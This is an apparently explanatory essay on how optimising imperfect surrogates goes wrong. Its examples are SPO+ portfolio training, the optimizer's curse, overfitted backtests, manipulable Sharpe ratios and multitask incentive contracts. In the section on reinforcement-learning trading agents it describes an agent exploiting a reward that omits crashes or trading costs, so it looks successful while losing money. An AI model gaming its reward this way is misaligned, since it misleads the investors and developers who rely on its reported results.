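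## Surrogates used because the true loss is hard to optimise

A small fund that buys shares in large companies avoids several of these problems. The companies do not change their behaviour to attract its money, and a month later the fund can look up the return on every share, including those it did not buy, and calculate what any past portfolio would have earned. Training software to choose good portfolios is still hard, because the loss the fund wants to minimise has no useful gradient for the usual learning algorithms to follow.

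### Accurate forecasts and good portfolios

Investment software often works in two stages. A model predicts each asset's return for the next month, and an optimiser finds the portfolio that would be best if the predictions were right. Developers usually train the model to minimise the squared error of its predictions, which doesn't measure how those errors affect the optimiser's choice of portfolio.

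Suppose a fund puts all its money in the asset with the highest predicted return. Asset A goes on to return 3% and asset B returns 2%.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Mean squared error | Asset chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.36 | B | 1 point |
| 8.0% | 1.0% | 13.00 | A | 0 points |

The first forecast is much more accurate, but the second gives the better portfolio. Decision-focused learning tries to train the model on the quality of the decision rather than the accuracy of the forecast, which here means minimising regret. Researchers measure regret against the best choice in hindsight, so their figures include bad luck. But that benchmark is the same for every forecast, so the model with the lowest average regret also has the highest average return.

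Most training algorithms work in small steps. They calculate how the loss would change if they adjusted each parameter slightly, then move the parameters in the direction that reduces it. If the algorithm raises the first forecast for A from 2.4% to 2.5%, or even to 2.59%, the regret is still one point. It drops to zero only when the forecast passes 2.6%. The slope of the regret is therefore zero everywhere except at the tie, where the regret jumps and has no slope.

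A developer could smooth out the jump by penalising concentrated portfolios during training, so that money moves gradually from one asset to the other. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) shows that the smoothed regret still has large flat regions. A mild penalty might split the money when the two forecasts are within a point of each other, but a model that puts B ahead by three points would still choose only B, even after a small adjustment. In the paper's tests on problems such as finding short routes and siting warehouses, training on a surrogate loss gave lower regret on new cases than minimising the smoothed regret directly.

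### The SPO+ loss

The best-known surrogate for this purpose comes from Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, who call it SPO+. Let r be the actual returns, r̂ the predicted returns and w the share of the fund in each asset, so that r·w is the portfolio's return. Let w* be the portfolio that would have earned the most. For a fund that maximises its return,

SPO+ = max over w of [(2r̂ − r)·w] − (2r̂ − r)·w*

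With two assets, this reduces to

SPO+ = max(0, winner's actual lead − 2 × winner's predicted lead)

In the example, A won by one point.

| Predicted lead of A over B | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 points | 1 | 1.4 |
| −0.1 points | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 points | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 points | 0 | 0 |
| 7 points | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ falls steadily where regret is flat, so the algorithm can follow its slope to raise the forecast for A relative to B. The loss reaches zero only when A's predicted lead is at least half its actual lead. Mandi and colleagues point out that this margin makes a small change in the forecasts less likely to flip the choice.

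SPO+ is never smaller than the regret. Let ŵ be the portfolio that the fund chooses using its predictions. The maximum over all portfolios is at least as large as the value at ŵ, so

SPO+ ≥ (2r̂ − r)·ŵ − (2r̂ − r)·w* = 2(r̂·ŵ − r̂·w*) + (r·w* − r·ŵ)

The last bracket is the regret. The bracket before it cannot be negative, because ŵ has the highest predicted return of any portfolio. A model with a low average SPO+ therefore has a low average regret. SPO+ is also convex in the predictions, so an algorithm training a linear model cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

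### When minimising SPO+ also minimises regret

The forecasting rule that minimises an upper bound on the true loss may not minimise the true loss itself. Statisticians call a surrogate loss Fisher consistent if the rule that minimises its expected value also minimises the expected true loss, a definition that *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) sets out for a related loss. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that SPO+ is not always Fisher consistent, but prove that it is when the distribution of returns meets certain conditions and only one portfolio is best for the average returns.

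With two assets, symmetry is the condition that matters most. Suppose A's lead over B varies continuously and symmetrically around a positive average, m. A small increase in the predicted lead, d, reduces SPO+ in months when A wins by more than 2d and increases it in months when B wins. The effects balance when these months are equally common. By symmetry, A wins by more than 2m as often as B wins, so average SPO+ is lowest when d = m, the true average lead.

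SPO+ can favour the wrong asset when returns are not symmetrically distributed. Suppose A beats B by one point in 80% of months and trails it by ten points in the other 20%, as it might if it earns income by insuring other investors against crashes. B is better by 1.2 points a month on average. But the expected SPO+ loss is lowest when the model predicts that A will lead by half a point, so the fund buys A. Its average regret is 2.0 points a month, compared with 0.8 if it had bought B. A model trained to minimise squared error would have predicted the true average difference, and the fund would have bought B.

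Elmachtoub and Grigas show that, when the conditions hold, the same forecast, the average return given the inputs, minimises expected regret, SPO+ and squared error. SPO+ then has no advantage for a developer with a perfectly flexible model and unlimited data. It should have an advantage when the model is too simple to represent the true relation, and in the 2022 version of their paper Elmachtoub and Grigas report significant improvement in their experiments, particularly in this case. However, the consistency proof does not cover such models, because it assumes the forecast can take any value for each set of inputs.

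Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, calculate how much regret can remain when a model's SPO+ loss is close to the lowest possible. Their guarantee is much stronger if the set of permitted portfolios has a smoothly curved boundary. If a fund cannot sell short, its set has flat sides and corners, so only the weaker guarantee applies.

### Forecasts that work as ranking scores

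Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, tested SPO+ on monthly portfolios from 2020 to 2026. They used the stocks in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, a set of eight broad funds and a set of ten sector and style funds. Each month they trained a linear model on nine months of data and tuned it on three more. The optimiser then maximised the predicted return minus a risk penalty and a trading cost of 0.5%.

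The portfolios changed almost completely every month, with average turnover of about 95% on the Dow stocks, 84% on the broad funds and 86–88% on the sector funds. Turnover hardly varied as risk aversion rose from 0.1 to 50. Some of the detailed results, such as 95.71% and 84.29%, equal 67/70 and 59/70, which suggests that the software usually held one asset and replaced it in most months. An investor who picked one asset at random each month would have a turnover of about 97%, 88% and 90% on the three sets.

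SPO+ may not be the cause of the high turnover, because the same linear model trained for accuracy had a turnover of 93–94% on the Dow stocks, about 83% on the broad funds and 90% on the sector funds. However, the returns predicted by the SPO+ model swung far more than either the real returns or the accuracy-trained model's predictions.

Wang and Hasuike explain this by looking at how the optimiser uses a forecast. It gives each asset i a score,

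score = r̂ᵢ − 2λ(Σw)ᵢ − κsᵢ

The second term is the risk that a little more of the asset would add, where λ is risk aversion and Σ contains the variances and covariances of returns. The third is the trading cost, where κ is 0.5% and s is 1 for an asset the fund is buying and −1 for one it is selling. In the best portfolio, every asset the fund holds has the same score, and no other asset has a higher one. The forecasts therefore affect the choice of portfolio only by changing how the scores compare.

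If the model added 20 points to every forecast, the optimiser would choose the same portfolio and SPO+ would not change, since both of its terms would rise by 40 points. Training therefore does nothing to keep the average forecast realistic. It also does little to limit the gaps between forecasts. The table above shows no penalty for predicting a lead of seven points when the real one was one point. Exaggerating the gaps raises the loss when the ranking is wrong, but a model that ranks its training data well can reduce its loss by exaggerating them. A fund should not quote these forecasts to clients as expected returns.

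### Clipping, rescaling and partial adjustment

Wang and Hasuike tried three remedies, none of which changes the training. Clipping replaces any forecast outside the range from −10% to 10% with the nearer limit. Rescaling stretches or shrinks each month's forecasts so that the lowest is −10% and the highest is 10%. With partial adjustment, the fund starts with equal amounts in every asset and each month moves only a tenth of the way towards the portfolio that the optimiser recommends. These are the results with a risk aversion of 20:

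| Method | Turnover, Dow stocks | Return ÷ volatility, Dow stocks | Broad funds | Sector funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO+ | 96% | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Clipping | 57% | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Rescaling | 95% | −0.09 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
| Partial adjustment | 10% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Clipping and partial adjustment | 6% | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Rescaling and partial adjustment | 9% | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
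| Training for accuracy | 93% | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Rescaling barely affects turnover because it keeps the order of the forecasts, but clipping can create ties. If forecasts are capped at 10%, two stocks with forecasts of 30% and 50% both end up at 10%, and the trading cost then gives the fund a reason to keep whichever stock it already owns.

Partial adjustment caps turnover at 10%, so turnover was bound to fall. Returns might have improved mostly because the fund became much more diversified. After a year, 28% of the money is still in the original equal split and the rest is spread over twelve monthly choices. The study does not compare these results with a fund that holds equal amounts of everything, or apply partial adjustment to the accuracy-trained model, so it cannot show how much SPO+ contributed to the improvement.

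### Evidence from other portfolios

An earlier test by the same researchers was more favourable. In *Smart Predict-then-Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026), Wang and Hasuike report that SPO+ earned 14.05% a year on US funds from 2016 to 2024, after trading costs, while training for accuracy earned 9.00%. The Sharpe ratios were 0.785 and 0.659. (The paper misprints the last term of the SPO+ formula, but the tests used a standard software library, so this probably did not affect them.)

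The paper's results do not support its conclusion that decision-focused methods consistently did better. Four of the seven decision-focused versions had a lower Sharpe ratio than the accuracy-trained model, including one that penalised concentrated portfolios and one designed to withstand larger forecasting errors. About 70% of the extra growth from basic SPO+ came in two years, 2020 and 2024. A Sharpe ratio measured over nine years has a standard error of roughly 0.33, so a difference of 0.13 could easily be due to chance unless the two portfolios' returns were very highly correlated.

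Other researchers have gone back to optimising the decision loss itself. In *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation* (2026), Nosaka, Ikeda and Takano add the conditions for an optimal portfolio to the training problem as constraints and give it to a general-purpose solver. Their risk penalty also makes holdings change more gradually than in the two-asset example. The problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum. For stability, they keep the model's parameters close to those of a simpler method.

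They tested it on eight country funds and nine US sector funds from 2016 to 2025.

| Method | Sharpe ratio, country funds | Sharpe ratio, sector funds | Share of portfolio replaced each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision loss minimised directly | 1.10 | 1.14 | 50% and 43% |
| SPO+ | 0.63 | 0.81 | 9% and 16% |
| Training for accuracy | 0.79 | 0.63 | 57% and 61% |
| Equal amounts in every fund | 0.75 | 0.93 | 1% and 1% |

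SPO+ did worse than an equal split on both sets. Its low turnover also shows that the loss does not always cause the churning seen in the May 2026 study. Nosaka and colleagues trained on four years of data instead of nine months, used slower-moving inputs such as 12-month average returns, and replaced the risk penalty in SPO+ with a limit on risk. Any of these differences could have made the portfolios more stable.

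Minimising the decision loss directly gave the best Sharpe ratios, but the optimisation leaves out trading costs and the results do not appear to deduct them. On the country funds, the method returned about 1.1 percentage points a year more than the S&P 500 index of US shares. It traded about 12 times the portfolio's value each year, so trading costs of 0.1% of the value traded would have wiped out the extra return.

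*Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Berden and colleagues, 2026) instead targets the average regret in the worst 10% of cases. Its method gives more weight during training to cases with a high SPO+ loss. On artificial portfolios with occasional large losses, this reduced tail regret only from 0.42 to 0.39. The reduction was larger on route-finding data with rare long delays, from 11.0 with ordinary SPO+ to 5.0, but training for accuracy gave 5.4.

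An investment can have low tail regret and still lose money. Suppose a stock loses 1% in nine months out of ten and gains 15% in the tenth, while cash always earns nothing. An investor in cash misses a 15% gain in the tenth month, while an investor in the stock is never more than 1% behind cash. Minimising tail regret therefore favours the stock, although only cash avoids losses.

### Whether next month's return is the right goal

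Even a perfect surrogate loss would only help a system pursue the objective its designers chose. Suppose a system chooses between two funds each month for a client who is saving for five years. One fund earns 0.5% every month. The other is equally likely to gain 30% or lose 25%, so its average monthly return is 2.5%. A system that maximises next month's expected return will choose the second fund every time and have zero regret by that measure.

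After five years, the client's average result is more than four times her original savings, but this average depends on a few very lucky outcomes. In the median case, she has 30 good months and 30 bad ones, and is left with 47% of her original savings. The steady fund would turn every £100 into £135. A large enough risk penalty would lead the system to choose the steady fund, but only the client can say how large the penalty should be.

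## What strong optimisation does to an imperfect surrogate

A surrogate can be accurate for almost every action and still lead an optimiser to choose a bad one. The optimiser takes the action with the highest score, which may be high because the action is good or because the surrogate overrates it. The more actions the optimiser compares, the more likely it is to find one that the surrogate badly overrates.

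### A bound on regret

Buckman and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. As before, action x₁ maximises the true objective f and x₂ maximises the surrogate f̂, which is now measured in the same units. For any action x,

f(x₁) − f(x₂) = [f(x₁) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x₂)] + [f̂(x₂) − f(x₂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because x₂ has the highest surrogate score. The last bracket is the amount by which the surrogate overrates the chosen action, so it cannot exceed the largest overestimate among all actions. Dropping the middle bracket and splitting the first one gives

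regret ≤ [f(x₁) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] + max(f̂ − f)

This is true for every x, so we can choose the x that makes the bound smallest. The two brackets are small if there is at least one good action that the surrogate doesn't badly underrate. The last term is small only if the surrogate doesn't badly overrate any action.

In the credit card example, expected profit is correct for customers A and B but £220 too high for C, because it leaves out that amount of harm. The bound is £0 + £0 + £220 = £220 with x = B, but with x = C it falls to £150, which equals the bank's regret.

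No tighter bound of this kind is possible in general. Suppose one action is worth 0 and another is worth 1, but the surrogate gives both a score of 1. If the software picks the worthless one, the regret and the bound are both 1. (The paper breaks this tie the other way, which would make the regret zero, but this appears to be a slip.)

Overestimates and underestimates therefore have very different effects. If the bank has one increase to give and rates the best customer correctly, it can underrate everyone else by any amount and still choose the best customer. But a single large overestimate can lead it to choose a much worse one, even if the surrogate's average error is tiny.

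### When extra options hurt

Having more options can make the result worse when a decision-maker relies on a surrogate, but not when it knows the true value of every action. When C is added to the profit-maximising bank's candidates, the bank switches from a choice worth £90 to one worth −£60.

The danger is greatest when most of the extra options are poor and the owner knows little about them. Suppose a fund has one sound strategy that it knows will earn £1 million a year. It also considers untested strategies that would earn nothing, and its estimates of their profits have a standard error of £0.5 million. The fund picks the wrong strategy 2% of the time when it considers one untested strategy, 21% of the time with ten, and 90% of the time with 100.

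Buckman and colleagues propose pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. If the fund subtracts two standard errors, an untested strategy needs an estimate above £2 million to be chosen, and the chance of a mistake with 100 untested strategies falls from 90% to 0.3%. But the fund will also miss some good strategies. If the only untested strategy is really worth £1.5 million, the fund would choose it 84% of the time without the penalty and 16% with it.

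### Why the winner disappoints

Even a surrogate that is right on average will usually overrate the action it ranks highest. Suppose each fund's measured return is the sum of its true skill and its luck, which are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. Because skill and luck have the same distribution, their expected values given the measured return are equal. These add up to the measured return, so each is half of it. This also holds for the fund with the highest return, because the other funds' returns contain no further information about its skill.

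If skill and luck both have a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 100 funds will score about 7.1 points above average but have only about 3.5 points of skill. An investor who believes the score will be disappointed by about 3.5 points. Her regret is only about 1.5 points, because the most skilful of the 100 funds has about 5.0 points of skill.

Choosing from 1,000 such funds would increase her disappointment to 4.6 points but also raise the winner's skill to 4.6 points, so the extra options help her. This can change if the scores sometimes contain large errors. If one fund in 1,000 has a data error that adds 50 points to its return, the winner's average skill is 2.2 points with ten funds, 3.2 with 100 and only 1.9 with 1,000, because with 1,000 funds the winner is often the one with the error.

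*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this disappointment its name. In its simplest example, three options are all worth zero and each estimate is unbiased with a standard error of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly best, but more slowly than the paper first reported. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) raised it from 0.22 to 0.54 for options whose true values are one standard error apart.

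Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which pull each estimate towards what the investor would have expected before seeing it. In the fund example, this means halving every score. If all the scores are equally noisy, the ranking stays the same, so the adjustment removes the disappointment but not the regret. If some scores are noisier than others, the adjustment can change the choice. Suppose a new fund scores 8% and an older fund scores 5%, and that luck has three times the variance of skill for the new fund but the same variance as skill for the older one. The investor should expect 2% from the new fund and 2.5% from the older one.

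The correction depends on knowing how much true skill varies between funds. If no fund had any skill, halving the winner's score would still leave it far too high.

### The best of 100 backtests

A backtest applies an investment strategy to past prices to see how it would have performed. Researchers can backtest thousands of versions of a strategy and keep the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. This ratio is the strategy's average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return.

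Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best version will look when none of them has any skill. Over y years of data, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of one such strategy is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√y. For N independent strategies, the expected value of the highest ratio is about

[0.423 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × z(1 − 1/(eN))] / √y

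Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and e is about 2.718. With 100 strategies and five years of data, this is

(0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68) / √5 = 1.13

More data reduce the figure slowly. To bring the expected best ratio down to 0.5, the researcher would need nearly 26 years of prices.

With five years of data, the chance of finding a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 is 44% after trying 45 independent strategies, 72% after 100 and 96% after 250. Bailey and colleagues overstate this chance when they say that anyone who tries more than 45 is almost guaranteed to find one.

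They also show how convincing a worthless strategy can look. They generated about four years of random daily prices, then searched for the best monthly trading rule by varying the entry day, the holding period, the point at which to cut losses, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule entered on the 11th business day and held for four days. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.27, and a standard test gave a probability of less than 1% that the true ratio was below zero. The search covered thousands of rules, but 1.27 is about what the formula gives for 100 independent ones, probably because many of the rules made nearly the same trades.

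A researcher can hold back some data and test the winning strategy on it, which gives a fair result the first time. But if the strategy fails and the researcher keeps testing others on the same data, that data becomes part of the search.

Bailey and colleagues go further and argue that a good backtest can predict losses. In one simulation, they adjusted each random series so that all of them had the same average return over the whole period, so a series that did well in the first half had to do badly in the second. They found the same pattern when a strategy's cumulative profit tended to return to a fixed level. Without either condition, the strategy with the best backtest had later returns that averaged zero, so an overfitted backtest usually contains no information about the future.

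### Correcting for the search

An investor who knows how many strategies a researcher tried can adjust the best result for that number. Suppose the best of 100 independent strategies has a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. A single strategy without skill would do this well 0.04% of the time, but the best of 100 such strategies would do so 3.9% of the time. The result is therefore only as impressive as a ratio of 0.79 from a strategy tested alone. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, describe a method for this kind of reduction, which they call a haircut.

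In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) propose a correction that also allows for non-normal returns. It tests the measured ratio against the best result expected by chance, here 1.13, instead of against zero. With normal returns, the strategy in this example would reach a confidence level of 79%, below the usual standard of 95%. It would narrowly pass at that standard under the haircut calculation, so the choice of correction can determine whether an investor accepts a strategy.

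Neither result is the probability that the strategy works. If only one strategy in 10,000 works, most of those that pass will still have passed by chance. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists mistaking such a result for that probability among five common errors, along with failing to adjust for multiple tests.

Both corrections also need the number of trials, which Bailey and colleagues say researchers almost never report. Even an honest researcher may not know the number, since she may have chosen her idea because it worked in other people's backtests.

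### Portfolios that magnify errors

An optimiser that divides money between assets can magnify small errors in their estimated returns. In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Michaud said such optimisers maximise estimation error, because they favour assets whose returns the investor has overestimated.

Suppose two share funds each have a true expected return 5% above cash, a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The best portfolio holds equal amounts of each. An investor instead estimates 6% for the first and 4% for the second. This error is small, since the gap estimated from five years of data has a standard error of four percentage points. If she can sell short, the standard formula gives a portfolio with 240% of her money in the first fund and −140% in the second.

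| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio she expects | True Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 240% and −140% | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Equal amounts | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Halving the estimated gap, as a Bayesian correction might, changes the weights to 145% and −45%, which are much less extreme but still far from equal.

In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal weights with 14 optimising methods on seven datasets and found that none consistently did better. They calculated that, for 25 assets that behaved like US shares, ordinary mean-variance optimisation would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal weights.

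Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the problem was estimating expected returns from short, recent samples. When they used longer samples or simple but plausible assumptions, optimised portfolios did better than equal weights. Both studies nevertheless blame poor estimates. Equal weights are a good choice for an investor who knows little about how her assets differ, but they waste the knowledge of a well-informed one.

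### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a measure and a goal, and choosing a lucky fund is an example of one of them. The paper's examples come mostly from outside finance, but each variant has a financial counterpart.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as with the best of 100 backtests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable whenever a measure is inexact.
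- **Extremal.** The optimiser reaches a region where the old relation no longer applies. Suppose a bank earns £46 a year from a typical customer with a £1,000 limit and £84 with a £2,000 limit. A straight line through these points predicts £578 at £15,000. If the true profit is 50L − 4L², where L is the limit in thousands of pounds, the bank would lose £150 at that limit. The best limit is £6,250, which earns £156.
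- **Causal.** The owner's own action changes the relation. A lender might notice that customers with paperless statements default less, because organised people tend to choose them. If it switches everyone to paperless statements, the defaults will continue and the statements will no longer identify organised customers.
- **Adversarial.** Other people with different goals exploit the measure, as the subprime lenders did when investors paid only for hard information.

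More data of the same kind would reduce the noise in a backtest, but it would not help the lender with the paperless statements, because even a million past customers would show the same misleading association. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, likewise find that a model which ignores the causal structure behind its data can optimise a proxy at odds with the true goal. The bank with the £15,000 limit would need data from limits above £2,000, which it has never tried.

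Several variants can occur together. To attract clients, a fund manager might choose a strategy with rare, extreme losses, then benefit from the luck of not having suffered one yet.

### Raising a Sharpe ratio without skill

The Sharpe ratio treats unusually large gains as risk, so a fund can sometimes improve its ratio by giving up money. Suppose a fund is equally likely to return 10% or 30% above cash. Its average is 20% and its standard deviation is 10%, so its Sharpe ratio is 2. If it gave away most of the higher return, leaving either 10% or 12%, its ratio would rise to 11.

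Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) illustrate the problem in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year. Her annual profits are enormous and never negative, but they vary. Her strategy, spread across industries, would have had a Sharpe ratio of only 4.26 on US data from 1981 to 1999.

A real manager can earn regular income by selling options. Call options let the buyer purchase shares at a fixed price, so the manager gives up some of the profit when the market soars. Put options let the buyer sell shares at a fixed price, which insures the buyer against a fall but leaves the manager with extra losses when the market crashes.

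Goetzmann and colleagues work out the combination that raises the Sharpe ratio most. They assume an interest rate of 5% and a share index with an expected return of 15% and a volatility of 15%.

| Strategy over one year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.631 |
| Hold the index and sell calls at one price | 0.731 |
| Hold the index and sell both puts and calls | 0.743 |
| Best possible with any options on the index | 0.748 |

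None of these strategies requires skill at predicting prices. In the third, the manager sells 2.58 puts for every unit of the index, with a strike price 12% below the index's starting level. If the index fell by 40%, an investor who held only the index would have 60p left of each pound. The manager's fund would owe about 7p for every pound invested, even after counting the income from selling the options.

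The improvement from 0.631 to 0.743 takes crashes into account at their true probability. In a short record without a crash, the strategy can look much better. Suppose a fund gains an average of 0.5% above cash in ordinary months, with a standard deviation of 0.5%, but has a 1% chance each month of losing 60%. It loses about 0.1% a month on average. Yet it has a 55% chance of going five years without a crash, and its measured Sharpe ratio over those years would be about 3.5.

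Goetzmann and colleagues describe a hedge fund, Integral Investment Management, that claimed in 1998 to have the best Sharpe ratio in its industry. The fund appears to have earned part of its returns by selling options that insured buyers against falls in US shares. Its manager reportedly told clients that they could lose money only if the shares behind the options fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

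Selling options has also produced high Sharpe ratios in historical data. *Option Strategies* cites a study in which selling paired puts and calls on the S&P 500 had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.19, more than twice that of the share market. Broadie, Chernov and Johannes (2006), in *Understanding Index Option Returns*, argue that such ratios are a poor test of whether options are overpriced, because option returns are far from normally distributed. They find that even the very high returns from selling puts that insure against large falls are consistent with standard pricing models.

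A manager can also adjust his risk after seeing his early results. Goetzmann and colleagues show that if his average return so far is below that of cash, he can raise his expected ratio for the whole period by borrowing heavily to invest, so that a good second half outweighs the bad first one. After a good start, he should aim for future returns close to his past average, because even an unusually high return would increase the measured risk.

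Investors could use a measure that is harder to manipulate. *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007) derives one that resembles an average of the investor's utility from each period's return, so a large loss counts for much more than several small ones. This removes the reward for giving up large gains. But no measure calculated from 60 ordinary months can reflect a later crash.

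*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that managers without skill can exploit any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance, collecting a sizeable part of the fees. Delaying payment, reclaiming bonuses and fining managers for losses reduce the problem but do not remove it.

### Trading agents and their rewards

A trading agent built with reinforcement learning can end up selling crash insurance even if nobody intended it. The developer defines a reward, such as each month's return, and training searches for a policy (a rule for what to trade in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible. If the training data contain no crash, the strategy of the insurance-selling fund above would seem to earn 0.5% a month more than cash, even though its true average is a loss.

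The reward can also leave something out. Suppose an agent trades once a day and makes 0.05% each time before costs, but the reward ignores the 0.08% cost of each trade. Over 250 trading days, the reward adds up to a gain of 12.5%, while the investor loses 7.5%. A study that reported only the reward would make this agent look successful.

Buckman and colleagues' theory applies directly to agents that learn from a fixed set of past data. They argue that in most real tasks, good policies are rare and the data contain little information about most of the others. An agent that does not allow for error in its estimates will then probably choose a bad policy that it has overrated, as the fund with 100 untested strategies did. Their experiments used a simple grid world and four small video games, so they do not show how large the effect is in markets.

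A pessimistic agent subtracts a penalty from the estimated value of policies about which it has little data. If the penalty is based on uncertainty, the limit on regret depends on how well the data cover at least one good policy, rather than on the policy the agent knows least about. This guarantee requires a reliable measure of uncertainty, but Buckman and colleagues say nobody knows how to calculate one for neural networks, which many trading agents use. A simpler version penalises the agent for departing from the behaviour in its training data. It doesn't need a measure of uncertainty, but the agent may never find the best policy, however much data it has.

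Agents built on language models are harder to backtest. A model trained on news articles published up to 2025 may already contain information about which shares rose in 2023. A test on 2023 prices would then partly measure its memory, so the developer needs results from the period after its training data ends.

Such tests are often too short to distinguish skill from luck. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly 1/√y, where y is the length of the test in years, so it is 2.0 for a three-month test and 1.0 for a one-year test. An agent with a true ratio of 1 could plausibly show anything from −3 to 5 after three months. A developer would need about eight years of results to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an agent with no skill at the usual 5% significance level. The test would have to be longer still if the developer had tried several agents and reported only the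 best.

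## Designing a system around a surrogate

Optimisation magnifies the errors in a surrogate, and no test will find all of them in advance. A designer can still choose a surrogate whose errors do less damage, and monitor it for failure. Economists have long studied a similar problem in pay. An employer that cannot measure everything an employee contributes has to reward something it can measure, and the employee adjusts her work to earn the reward.

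### Choosing a measure by the actions it rewards

A measure is useful if the actions that raise it also raise the goal. A high past correlation between the two does not show this, so choosing the measure that has followed the goal most closely can be a mistake. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) draws on work by the economist George Baker to explain why. A division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle. But a manager who receives a bonus for earnings can raise them by cancelling research that would have been profitable later, which makes the company less valuable.

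Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, risk and distortion. Risk comes from random variation that the employee cannot control. Distortion is the mismatch between how her actions affect the measure and how they affect the goal.

In a simple case, distortion has an exact cost. Suppose an employee divides her work between two tasks, with efforts a₁ and a₂, and

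value to the employer = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

measured performance = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂

Her effort costs her ½(a₁² + a₂²), and she earns a bonus of b for each unit of measured performance. She increases each effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earns, so she chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. The value she produces, minus the cost of her effort, is then

b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²)

This is highest when b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)/(g₁² + g₂²), which gives a payoff of (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)²/[2(g₁² + g₂²)]. If the employer could reward value directly, she would choose a₁ = f₁ and a₂ = f₂, for an ideal payoff of ½(f₁² + f₂²). Dividing one by the other gives

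best achievable share = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂)² / [(f₁² + f₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)] = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between the arrows (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), as Budde (2006) shows in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*.

If both tasks matter equally, their effects on value are (1, 1). If the measure records only the first task, their effects on the measure are (1, 0). The angle between these two vectors is 45 degrees, and the best achievable share is one half, because the employee never does the second task. A larger bonus does not help, because at twice the best rate she would do so much of the first task that her effort would cost as much as it produced, and the payoff would fall to zero.

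The formula assumes that doing more of one task does not make the other harder or easier. In Budde's main example, each task makes the other easier, and the best share rises from one half to three-quarters. If the tasks instead make each other harder to the same degree, the best share falls to one quarter. A designer should therefore consider how people or software will respond to a measure, as well as what the measure includes.

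A bank can apply the same test to a surrogate for card limits, but it needs data on customers whose limits changed for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Borrowing fails the test for the low-scoring cardholders in Agarwal and colleagues' study, because higher limits increased their borrowing but reduced profit.

### When to weaken an accurate measure

An employer may do best to offer little reward even for work it can measure perfectly, if that work takes time away from work it cannot measure. Suppose a bank knows how many applications a loan officer processes but cannot measure how carefully she checks applicants' circumstances. Each extra application is worth £10 to the bank. If it takes time away from checks worth £6, the right bonus is £4 per application. If it takes time away from checks worth £10 or more, the bank should pay no bonus.

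Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, derive the general rule. When the measure is exact, it becomes

bonus = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the employee's cost of effort, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes risk, the bonus should usually be smaller still.

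In the extreme case, where the tasks compete completely for the worker's time and the job is worthless without the unmeasured one, the best contract is a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this helps to explain why managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically received no explicit bonus, while franchisees running similar restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. Franchisees benefit from the restaurant's long-term value and so have a reason to protect it, which a manager with a sales bonus might lack.

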